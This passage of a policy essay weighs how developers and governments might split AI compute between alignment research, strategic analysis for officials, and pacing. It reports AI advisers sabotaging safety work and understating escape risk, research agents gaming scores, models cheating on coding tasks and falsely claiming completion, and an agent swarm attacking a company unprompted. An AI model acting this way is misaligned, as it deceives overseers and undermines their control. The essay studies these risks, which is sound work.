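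The attention view is more useful for deciding how to spend the reserve. Most of the compute should go to selection and checking, rather than to having 300 agents each write a memo. The agents should run on models from several developers, so that what reaches a minister doesn't depend on one model's blind spots. The government would also need human auditors. In the example above, six auditors reading rejected memos for two hours a day would find, on average, only about one of the five memos that one official's filter had wrongly rejected. Fifty officials with separate filters would need 300 auditors for even that much checking. Sharing filters would cut that number, but each mistake would then affect more officials.

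## The case for spending safety compute on alignment research first

Human auditors and models from rival developers can catch many of an AI adviser's honest mistakes, but they would have more trouble catching an adviser that writes its memos to serve hidden goals. This worry supports the view that a developer should spend its safety compute (the compute it gives to reducing risks from its own models) on alignment research first. On this view, advice from a misaligned system is useless or harmful, and the period in which AI can help with alignment will be too short to divide between alignment and other work.

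### Where the view comes from

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two feedback loops. One could drive a software-driven takeoff. In the other, AI systems that people can use safely help make the next systems safe. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if only the first loop gets AI labor, Carlsmith expects disaster unless developers hold back a great deal. He calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he said that whether it can be done safely is "basically the key question for solving alignment".

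Carlsmith calls the scarce early window the "sweet spot", a stage at which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet take control from humanity, given the precautions against it. He is unsure that this stage will exist and doubts that it would last long. Alignment research would also face a deadline with each new model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, analyses a plan in which each generation of AI researchers helps to establish that the next one is safe. If that work is late, the developer has to wait or deploy a model it does not understand.

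Alignment teams at the leading companies have had similar plans. OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had promised 20 percent of the compute it then had, aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher." It wanted to use "vast amounts of compute" to run many copies, which would then work on aligning superintelligence. Carlsmith defends this order in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), arguing that a trustworthy superintelligence could also do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. Building a trustworthy researcher of that level therefore can't be harder than building a trustworthy superintelligence, and is probably much easier.

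These arguments don't imply that all safety compute should go to alignment. Carlsmith also lists forecasting, risk assessment and helping rival developers negotiate as ways to use AI for safety. The strict version of the argument, which would give alignment all the safety compute, adds to his ranking the claim that advice has no value until alignment succeeds.

An AI system that wanted power would have reason to do ordinary work well and safety work badly, a danger that Carlsmith calls "differential sabotage". For example, it might tell officials that a new model had a 2 percent chance of escaping control when its own estimate was 20 percent. That advice would be worse than none if it led officials who would otherwise have been cautious to approve the model.

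But the developer would use the same system, or one much like it, to do the alignment research, and the system could sabotage that too. Carlsmith accepts this. He writes that getting safe alignment research out of scheming AIs, meaning systems that covertly pursue their own goals, "should scare us", and he would consider it only as a temporary measure with strong checks on the work. Distrust of the AI system therefore justifies putting alignment research ahead of strategic analysis only if alignment research is also easier to check.

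### Results so far

Anthropic's experiments are the best evidence that some of it is. The first was *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which imitates people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. A score of zero means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100 percent means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Anthropic's models scored 97 percent, and two human researchers scored 23 percent.

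The two humans, both members of the research team, spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings and code, needed less than five days, a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000 in chips and model use. The humans were adjusting old methods while the agents could invent new ones, so the result is weak evidence about how the agents compare with researchers who are free to invent.

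The August study covers more problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and reading one another's results. They aimed for a high combined score on three to five public tests, and that score was zero if any test showed no improvement.

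The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each to write an idea but could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that people should choose the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find.

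The agents also did about equally well whether or not they started from a human idea, with 30 runs of each kind. For failures that existing tests measure, the scarce human contribution therefore seems to be the tests. Wen and colleagues likewise concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from ideas and experiments to designing evaluations.

### Compute, cheating and production models

These experiments took very little compute. In the August study, each method got about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. If all 1,601 methods used their full allowance, training took about 800 chip-hours, or $2,400 at $3 an hour. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960 per failure. Scoring the models added to the cost. Even the earlier experiment, at $18,000, cost only about what Anthropic spent on compute every 15 seconds in the third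 quarter of 2026.

So alignment research of this kind doesn't need to displace strategic analysis. Harder problems would require more compute. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments, but that this could change fast. If the early training that gives models their general knowledge turned out to make them scheme, researchers would have to repeat that training in different ways to learn how to prevent scheming.

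The agents also cheated, although the August study detected it in only 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The cheating was more inventive in the earlier experiment, where an agent could learn the right answer to a question by sending the scoring system both possible answers and seeing which raised its score. None of the researchers had predicted this.

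The safeguards also missed some side effects. The version on Anthropic's site, which has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the models followed instructions less well after training to fix each of the ten failures, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check meant to reject harmful methods rejected none, because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

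It is less clear whether the methods work on the models that companies sell. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The August study had a better result. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and only about 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

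Agents can therefore already do useful alignment research when they have a test score to improve. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another example, an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some successful attempts to get round a model's rules.

### Combining the evidence

To decide whether to deploy a model, a developer has to combine all such evidence into one judgement of whether it is safe, which Bowkis and colleagues call the overall safety assessment. They argue that automated research could make this assessment badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

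Part of the problem is that tests can share a weakness. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is scheming. The model then passes five tests, each of which a scheming model would pass half the time and an honest model always. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five, and the chance that this model is scheming falls to 0.8 percent. If all five tests have the same blind spot, so that a model that fools one fools them all, the chance is still 11 percent. Every individual result is correct in both cases. Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlaps to become more common when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share their training and produce far more studies than people can compare.

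People may also fail to notice errors in a single study. Developers use human approval to train AI researchers, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. Later experiments usually expose such errors in other sciences, but in alignment, a developer might learn of the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.

These arguments concern future systems, but current ones already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of coding tasks that were impossible to complete, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 percent of the time.

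### How far people can check each kind of work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest kind to judge is measured by a number that goes up or down. Ordinary science is harder, though experiments and mathematics expose most mistakes over time. What he calls conceptual research is the hardest, because people can only think and argue about it. He includes philosophy, futurism and some alignment research, such as working out how an AI system might become dangerous or whether the evidence shows that it is safe.

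| Output | What people can check it against | How soon | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for measured alignment failures | Scores, including on hidden tests | Hours | Agents exploit the score, or the test misses the real danger |
| Conceptual alignment work, including overall safety assessments | Expert argument | Perhaps only after deployment | Reviewers miss persuasive errors, or the evidence shares a flaw |
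| Forecasts for the next few months | What happens | Days to months | Too few questions, or a model that already knows the answers to past ones |
| Long-range strategy | Expert argument and the record on shorter forecasts | Years, or never | Nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done |

The order of the rows is not a ranking. Short-range forecasts are easier to check than conceptual alignment work, and Carlsmith writes that he is generally less worried about judging AI forecasts than about judging alignment research, or at least the conceptual part of it. Long-range strategy and the overall safety assessment are similarly hard to check, because people must act on both before they can find out whether they are right.

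So checkability is a reason to start with measured alignment failures and short-range forecasts, but not to prioritize alignment research as a whole over strategic analysis.

A better argument for putting alignment research first is that it could make strategic advice from AI easier to check. Carlsmith proposes giving people flawed philosophical arguments whose errors they can't find alone, and testing whether AI assistance helps them. Researchers could also hide recent events from a model and test whether people who don't know the outcome can use it to make good forecasts, or score AI policy advice against what happens in a simulated society. The results would help officials judge strategic memos and researchers judge safety assessments.

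Such methods may not work well enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they split the task into small parts and heard AI systems debate it. One LessWrong reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that alignment research has a lasting disadvantage, because developers can ultimately judge capability research by hard measures such as revenue, while people have to assess alignment with their own faulty judgement. If that is right, more compute would help capability research more than alignment research, however hard the alignment teams tried.

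### What alignment research cannot decide

Someone still has to decide how much alignment research is enough. Bowkis and colleagues count dividing resources between research directions, along with the safety assessment itself, among the tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed. An agent's success at raising test scores doesn't show whether the tests cover the danger, or whether another month of work is worth the risk that a rival gets there first. Developers need strategic analysis to answer these questions, and the answers determine how useful the alignment research is.

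Carlsmith thinks slowing or pausing AI progress remains extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds, because doing a great deal of that research in the middle of a takeoff would still be very dangerous. Like Shulman, he suggests saving a limited amount of restraint for when AI can help most, so deciding when to stop also requires forecasting that moment.

Alignment researchers may also find evidence that a model is dangerous. A company could then tell its board, its government or its competitors, and each might respond differently. If nobody has worked out these options beforehand, the warning might not reach the people who could act on it.

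Some dangers would also remain after alignment succeeded. An AI system that reliably does what its users intend would help them seize power if they tried, unless its developer had trained it to refuse. Alignment research might make this danger worse by giving such users more dependable help.

Carlsmith notes that AI systems might be able to help rivals coordinate before they can help much with alignment. A developer that saved all its safety compute for alignment research could then miss the best time to work on coordination.

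Supporters of putting alignment research first can reply that officials could get much of this analysis from people, or from older models that they have better reason to trust. This reply is strongest for routine questions and weaker for forecasts of what the newest models will do, since older models may know little about them.

### Dividing 100 units

In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, alignment work gets 3 percent of the leading company's internal compute. Three percent of Anthropic's recent bill of about $40 billion a year would be $1.2 billion. If that were split into 100 equal units, each would be worth $12 million a year, almost enough to pay for 1,000 forecasts a day and 300 analyst agents working around the clock.

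Suppose the developer gives A units to alignment research and S = 100 − A to strategic analysis. Let 100 points be the value of alignment research if it gets everything. The best possible analysis is worth 20 points, and a single unit is enough to get half of that:

value of analysis = 20 × S / (S + 1)

The result depends on how the value of alignment research grows with compute. With falling returns, each extra unit adds less than the one before, as when agents find the best fixes early and then stop improving. A simple formula for this is 10√A. With rising returns, each extra unit adds more, because half a solution to the alignment problem does little good. A formula for that is A²/100. The total points are:

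| Alignment | Strategy | Falling returns | Rising returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 109 | 108 |
| 98 | 2 | 112 | 109 |
| 95 | 5 | 114 | 107 |
| 90 | 10 | 113 | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 45 |

The best share for strategy is about 5 units if returns are falling and 2 if they are rising. Even if the best analysis were worth as much as the whole alignment programme, those shares would be only about 13 and 6 units, because the first few units produce most of the value of analysis.

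Distrust of the adviser lowers these numbers. If the adviser is trustworthy with probability p, and bad advice does as much harm as good advice does good, the value of analysis is multiplied by 2p − 1. At p = 80 percent, the best shares fall to about 4 and 1.5 units. They reach zero at about 51 percent with falling returns and 55 percent with rising returns, so the strict rule follows only if the adviser is barely more likely than not to be trustworthy. This calculation still favours alignment, since it assumes that people can fully trust the same system's alignment research.

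The result is more sensitive to the cost of analysis. If analysts had to design and test their own tools, the high estimate of $2.8 billion a year would be more than twice the entire safety budget. If strategy therefore needed 20 units instead of one to get half its possible value, and the developer had a fully trusted adviser, the best share for strategy would be about 8 units with falling returns. With rising returns, the developer would do best to spend all its safety compute on alignment research, and a government that wanted better analysts would have to find the compute somewhere else.

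## The case for slowing AI research instead of reserving a share

Slowing automated AI research would free far more compute than a developer's whole safety budget provides. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the leading company uses 41 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and their experiments. A limit that halved this share would free about 3 million H100-equivalents, roughly twenty times as many as a one percent reserve would provide.

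The limit would also give officials more time. Halving the chips would stretch a year of progress to between 17 months and two years, depending on how sensitive the pace of research is to compute, whereas a one percent reserve would add less than four days. The reserve would give officials more analysis but almost no extra time to read it and act on it, so advocates of pacing would rather limit the research itself.

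### Pacing as reallocation

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Because they asked for the ability to slow down, people who disagreed about whether to use it could still sign.

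A month later, IFP published a report on what pacing could mean, because it found the word vague enough to cover many policies. It thought the evidence supported the letter's claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good remedy, rested more on argument. IFP's own version of pacing is conditional and has four steps:

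1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's centre for evaluating AI, writes guidelines in advance, with advice from AI companies, chip makers and outside evaluators.
2. The guidelines set thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that do AI research.
3. If a developer crosses a threshold, the government and the companies consider moving resources out of the risky research.
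4. Incentives then steer compute and staff towards wider use of existing AI, or towards work that makes further automation safer. That work could improve the models themselves or strengthen society's defences, for example against cyberattacks.

A developer that limited the pace of its AI research could still improve its models much faster than developers do today. IFP mainly wants to keep jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day.

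IFP proposes free compute for people who defend critical infrastructure and compute subsidies for alignment teams, but it doesn't list analysis for decision-makers among the uses for the freed compute. For that analysis it proposes mostly money and staff. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and 184 people, and would advise senior officials directly. That budget is about a fifth of the annual cost of one percent of Anthropic's compute, and most of it would presumably pay for staff.

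Officials could still buy analysis as ordinary customers, because the wider use of existing AI would include their own. But the plan itself depends on analysis to determine which kinds of research are dangerous, where to set the thresholds and whether a company has crossed one. IFP leaves open what the best use of the freed resources would be and whether the government should influence it.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They would still prepare for it, partly because a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. That would slow AI research but also leave fewer chips for other uses, including advice.

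### A treaty to delay superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, goes much further. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario the group calls Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and put the chips in data centres that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies would then keep training and selling AI under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.

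Under the plan described in 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, frontier training centres would publish their methods, while centres that serve customers would stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the plan, said in the interview that open research would make safety research go much better.

In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities, at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of AIs then work on alignment for several years in data centres they can't escape. At that scale, an analysis service with 5,000 agents for 50 senior officials would use fewer than one agent in 100,000, so compute for analysis would hardly be scarce.

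AI advisers also play a large part in Plan A. Today's forecasting tools grow into a wide range of advisers that voters, politicians and journalists use to compare policies. Astral Codex Ten presents them as the scenario's explanation for why governments would use the new technology well when they so often fail to use what they have. People would trust the advisers' warnings about where the alternatives lead, and politicians would follow.

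However, the president proposes the treaty in the late 2020s, after a series of alarming advances, while the advisers do most of their work in the 2030s. They help people use the extra time, but a wise president has to obtain that time mostly without them. Even in the 2030s, the advisers might not be good enough. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that AIs may be very difficult to make philosophically competent and may not become so by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

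The AI Futures Project does not want to go as slowly as possible, because its plan has to finish its work within a decade or two. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Hidden chips also become more dangerous the longer they run. As chips and algorithms improve, a small laboratory might eventually be able to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could then no longer verify a treaty by counting data centres.

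### A waiting period for new models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards a milder form of pacing. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

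Amodei had little sympathy for earlier calls to pause, because nobody could say how to use the time. Studying the models of 2023 to learn how to control powerful AI seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that today's models are good enough to learn from and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

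He proposes that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists his four priorities for the time gained: better-run operations, alignment, research on what happens inside models, and testing. He also writes that society needs time for public deliberation, but none of the four would supply analysts to the people deliberating.

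Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with a speed limit that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

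The mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from a model it could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. On the same count, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which at least falls within Amodei's "extra year or two". These are upper limits, because older models and human researchers would keep improving AI during each wait.

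Besides the extra time, the waiting period could give government analysts easier access to the newest model for strategic work. The rule would bar that model from capability research but not from forecasting or comparing policies, so for two or three months the analysts would not be competing with the developer's own researchers for it. The developer could still use its chips to do research with older models, so the government would have to pay for the compute or require the developer to provide it.

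### What governments have answered

The first official responses were discouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China said the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. This suspicion is understandable, since Amodei also wants to restrict the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

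China has not rejected international cooperation altogether. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the country's top diplomat spoke in mid-2026 of speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation.

At the end of November 2026, the speed limit was still a proposal, but governments had taken smaller steps. Amodei's second essay welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. It also credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with advocating something similar to his embedded evaluators. A hotline could warn a government about an accident, and evaluators could tell it more about what developers are doing, but neither slows the research.

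### Where the freed compute would go

A developer that had to do less research would look for the next most profitable use of its chips. By Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, cutting research and development by a quarter would free about 16 percent of its compute, enough to increase its capacity to serve users by almost half. Its customers already want more than it can supply, so most of the freed chips would probably go to serving them.

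IFP would count that as a success, because wider use is one of its two goals. Semafor's writer also thinks that existing models could drive years of growth if there were enough data centres to run them. More supply should also lower prices, which would help governments that buy analysis. Lower prices would do less for analysis that few private customers want, such as threat assessments, because cheaper compute doesn't create a buyer.

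A pacing law could address this directly by reserving a fixed share of the compute it frees. In the Anthropic example, a one percent reserve would need only about one sixteenth of the compute that the limit freed. The developer would lose the sales it could have made with those chips, but it would lose no research beyond what the limit had already stopped. A fixed share of the freed compute might therefore be easier to win than a reserve that the developer has to take out of its research. Neither IFP's list of uses nor Amodei's four priorities includes such a share.

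Loosely written limits might not free much compute. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its other models used most of the freed chips. A rule that covered only the newest model could likewise shift chips from one line of capability research to another. IFP's thresholds would be less prone to this problem because they would apply to activities rather than to particular models.

### Rivals and hidden chips

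A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. If all American developers stopped and China continued at its present pace, the lead would be gone after eight months. If they worked at half speed, it would last 16 months. Either way, progress at the frontier would be delayed by only eight months, well short of Amodei's year or two. To gain more time, the United States would need China to slow down as well, through an agreement or tighter limits on chips.

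The estimate could be too pessimistic. Chinese companies learn partly by copying the behaviour of American models, so they would probably progress more slowly as they got closer to the frontier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that China would go on to push the frontier far ahead, and thinks the remaining danger is manageable. Amodei maintains that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, because his answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

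People worried about AI disagree about whether the companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower, as Amodei does, has less reason to accept a sure loss of influence for a delay that might not happen.

Plan A avoids the problem of an unchecked rival only if China agrees and the agreement lasts. Each side would have to verify how the other used its chips, and the technology for doing so is not yet ready. Suppose China agreed but hid 1.5 percent of its chips. If research speed is proportional to the number of chips, a takeoff that would have taken a year on all of them would take about 67 years on the hidden ones. If speed rises with the square root of that number, the takeoff would take about eight years. The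 AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade falls between these figures.

That margin could shrink. Plan A publishes frontier research, so a secret project would start with the best methods in the world and could adopt each new one without doing the research itself. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked what would happen if the project discovered a brain-like design that needed far less compute. One of the plan's defenders replied that such sudden discoveries have been rare, and that Plan A gives no reason to expect more effort to go into finding them. That is a reasonable answer about sudden breakthroughs, but it doesn't address the steady gains that the plan itself would share.

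Other critics doubt that the politics would get that far. Semafor's writer compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside greed and personal interest. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that an American government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies, and that private ownership and a treaty with China may be incompatible. A treaty would still be possible after a takeover, but one government would hold all the compute, which is close to what the plan is meant to prevent.

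Astral Codex Ten replies that governments make large changes in a crisis and tend to choose from the plans already available, so Plan A only needs to be better than what they would otherwise choose. This is a fair defence of writing Plan A, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone will adopt it.

### Deciding when to slow

Pacing frees compute only after someone decides to pace, and that decision needs analysis. Officials have to judge whether a threshold has been crossed from evidence that developers mostly keep private. They also have to decide when to pause because, as Shulman warned, pausing too early could lose the chance to pause later.

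The time gained can also be wasted. A 90-day wait has about 64 working days, in which an official who reads ten memos a day could read 640. If analysts start only when the wait begins, many of those memos will arrive after the official has had to decide whether to extend the wait. A government would get much more from the 90 days if its analysts had already worked out what evidence would justify a longer wait and which concessions might persuade a rival to join.

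Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a post listing questions for further research, that many other proposals for surviving a takeoff exist, but nobody has publicly worked through any of them in comparable detail. He wants a large set of competing scenarios so that people can find the hidden difficulties in each plan. His group spent most of a year on one. AI analysts could draft dozens and test them against one another, and would need little compute to begin. But they would have to do this work before any limit took effect, while developers still had other uses for every chip.

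## Whether racing developers would pay for public-interest analysis

Until a government limits AI research, developers decide what their own chips do. A developer in a race has little reason to lend any of them to analysts who work for the public, because it would bear the whole delay but share the benefit of better decisions with everyone, including its rivals. Reserving one percent of its chips would delay it by less than four days over a year, but it might still refuse if it thought four days could decide who came first.

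### A game between two developers

In a simple game with invented numbers, two equally matched developers, A and B, race for a prize worth 100, so each starts with a 50 percent chance of winning. Each decides whether to reserve one percent of its chips for analysis that anyone can use. If only one developer does so, its chance of winning falls by one percentage point, which lowers its expected winnings by 1, and its rival's chance rises by the same amount. Each reserve benefits the world by 20, and each developer receives 2 percent of that benefit, or 0.4, no matter who supplied the chips.

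Compared with no reserve at all, the payoffs are:

| | B reserves | B does not reserve |
|---|---|---|
| A reserves | A +0.8, B +0.8 | A −0.6, B +1.4 |
| A does not reserve | A +1.4, B −0.6 | A 0, B 0 |

If both reserve, their delays cancel out and each gains 0.4 from its own reserve and 0.4 from its rival's. If only A reserves, A gains 0.4 but loses 1, while B gains 0.4 from A's reserve plus the 1 that A loses.

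Whatever the other does, each developer is better off by 0.6 if it doesn't reserve resources for public-interest analysis. So neither reserves and both end up with 0, although both would prefer the 0.8 they would get if both reserved, and the world misses out on a benefit of 40. A developer is better off reserving without an agreement only if it captures more than 5 percent of the benefit, because 5 percent of 20 equals its loss of 1.

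A rule that bound both developers would leave each 0.8 better off, so both have a reason to support one. A government could also pay them. Slightly more than 0.6 each would be enough, so the government would spend about 1.2 to obtain a gain of 40.

If the developers faced the same choice every month and could see each other's decisions, they might cooperate without a rule. Each could reserve until the other stops, and then never reserve again. Stopping first would then bring 1.4 once and nothing afterwards, while continuing would bring 0.8 every month. Continuing is better as long as each month has at least a 43 percent chance of being followed by another. In a takeoff, though, the race might be nearly over, and a developer can't normally see what its rival's chips are doing.

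Jack Clark makes a similar argument about slowing down in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had said that companies worried about their unreleased models don't need permission to slow development. Clark replied that one company acting alone would not relieve the pressure on an industry competing to build more capable systems. Both claims hold in the game, because A can reserve at any time but would lose by doing so. Clark also said that Anthropic had slowed down several times before, but did not say what it slowed, when or for how long.

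### Where the cost of one point comes from

The most doubtful number in the game is the loss of a full point. Economists often model a contest by making each side's chance of winning depend on its effort raised to some power r:

A's chance = (A's effort)^r / [(A's effort)^r + (B's effort)^r]

If r = 1, a developer that cuts its effort by one percent loses only 0.25 points but gains 0.4 from its own reserve, so both developers reserve without being prompted. The loss is a full point if r = 4, which describes a race where a small lead matters a great deal. Developers who expect a takeoff have some reason to think they are in such a race, because the first to get better AI researchers could pull further ahead.

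A developer could also take the chips from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. If finishing the research would greatly improve what customers get, delay hurts them more, and the extra safety compute should come from the customers' share. If the improvement would be smaller, some should come from capability research as well.

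In Gan's main case, taking safety compute from customers and doing most of the safety work early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. These figures depend on an assumed starting risk, and they concern safety research, so they don't measure what policy analysis would achieve. But they suggest that a developer could give up a useful amount of compute without delaying its research.

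If a developer took the compute from paying customers instead of research, it would lose sales. Paying customers used at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so taking one percent of all its compute from them would cut their supply by at least 3.7 percent. Some customers would move to a rival. If the company had divided its chips sensibly, losing these sales would hurt it about as much as losing the research. But lost sales can be measured in money, so a government could compensate the company for them much more easily than for a lost lead.

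### What would raise a developer's share of the benefit

Developers need good strategy themselves, so they want to know which models governments might restrict and what their rivals will release. They get most of the benefit of finding out, but they would choose questions that matter to the company and often keep the answers private. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, therefore advises people who want to improve AI's analytical abilities to avoid problems that industry already has strong incentives to solve.

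Developers also have a reason to pay for policy analysis because they will have to follow any regulations that pass. When Anthropic set up a research institute in March 2026, it also announced that it was expanding its policy staff and opening an office in Washington. It later shared a draft bill with Congress. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law. Such work may be good, but officials have reason to doubt it because the company controls it.

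Regulation could change the game more directly if governments required every developer to reserve labor and compute for public-interest analysis. A voluntary scheme would leave the most careful developer with the −0.6 payoff. IFP similarly says that policies on automated AI research should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.

A developer that feared a catastrophe would have another reason to reserve chips. Each developer in the game expects to get 50 from the race, and a catastrophe would reduce that to zero. If its own reserve cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1.2 percentage points, the developer would recover the missing 0.6. That is a lot to expect from one percent of one company's chips, although a single well-timed warning might achieve it. The developer also has to believe in the danger while racing, and IFP worries that competition pushes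 companies to invest in capabilities rather than in better monitoring and control.

Reputation probably matters more to Anthropic than to most companies. It is a public benefit corporation, so its managers are legally required to consider some wider interests as well as profit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company against five goals, one of which is that AI strengthens democracy and global stability. A company that publishes such a report can claim credit for supporting public analysis, and would look bad if it later stopped that support.

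Staff can also press developers to pay for public-interest analysis, as they pressed for pacing in their July letter. A developer could easily lose more than one percent of its research effort if a few of its best people left. Staff did not ask companies in that letter to lend chips to analysts, though.

### What would lower it

The analysts might recommend stopping. If a developer had to stop alone, it would lose its whole chance of winning, worth 50. Even a 2 percent chance of that would add 1 to the expected loss from reserving, and the developer would then have to capture more than 10 percent of the benefit for reserving to be worthwhile. If both developers had to stop, their odds would stay even. So a developer has much more to fear from analysts who study it alone than from analysts who advise the whole industry to slow down.

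Anthropic's own analysis fits this pattern. *When AI builds itself*, which the company's institute produced partly from unpublished internal data, examines how far AI is speeding up AI development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, its message is that the world needs a plan to hit the brakes. This is evidence that analysts inside a company can reach a conclusion their employer's investors might dislike. But the advice is addressed to everybody, and Anthropic's chief executive soon gave much the same advice.

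Secrecy is harder to overcome. The most useful forecasts would be about the newest models, and publishing them would reveal to rivals what those models can do. The Anthropic Institute has promised to report candidly and to make full use of information that only developers have, but Anthropic cut much of the evidence from METR's report on the company's research.

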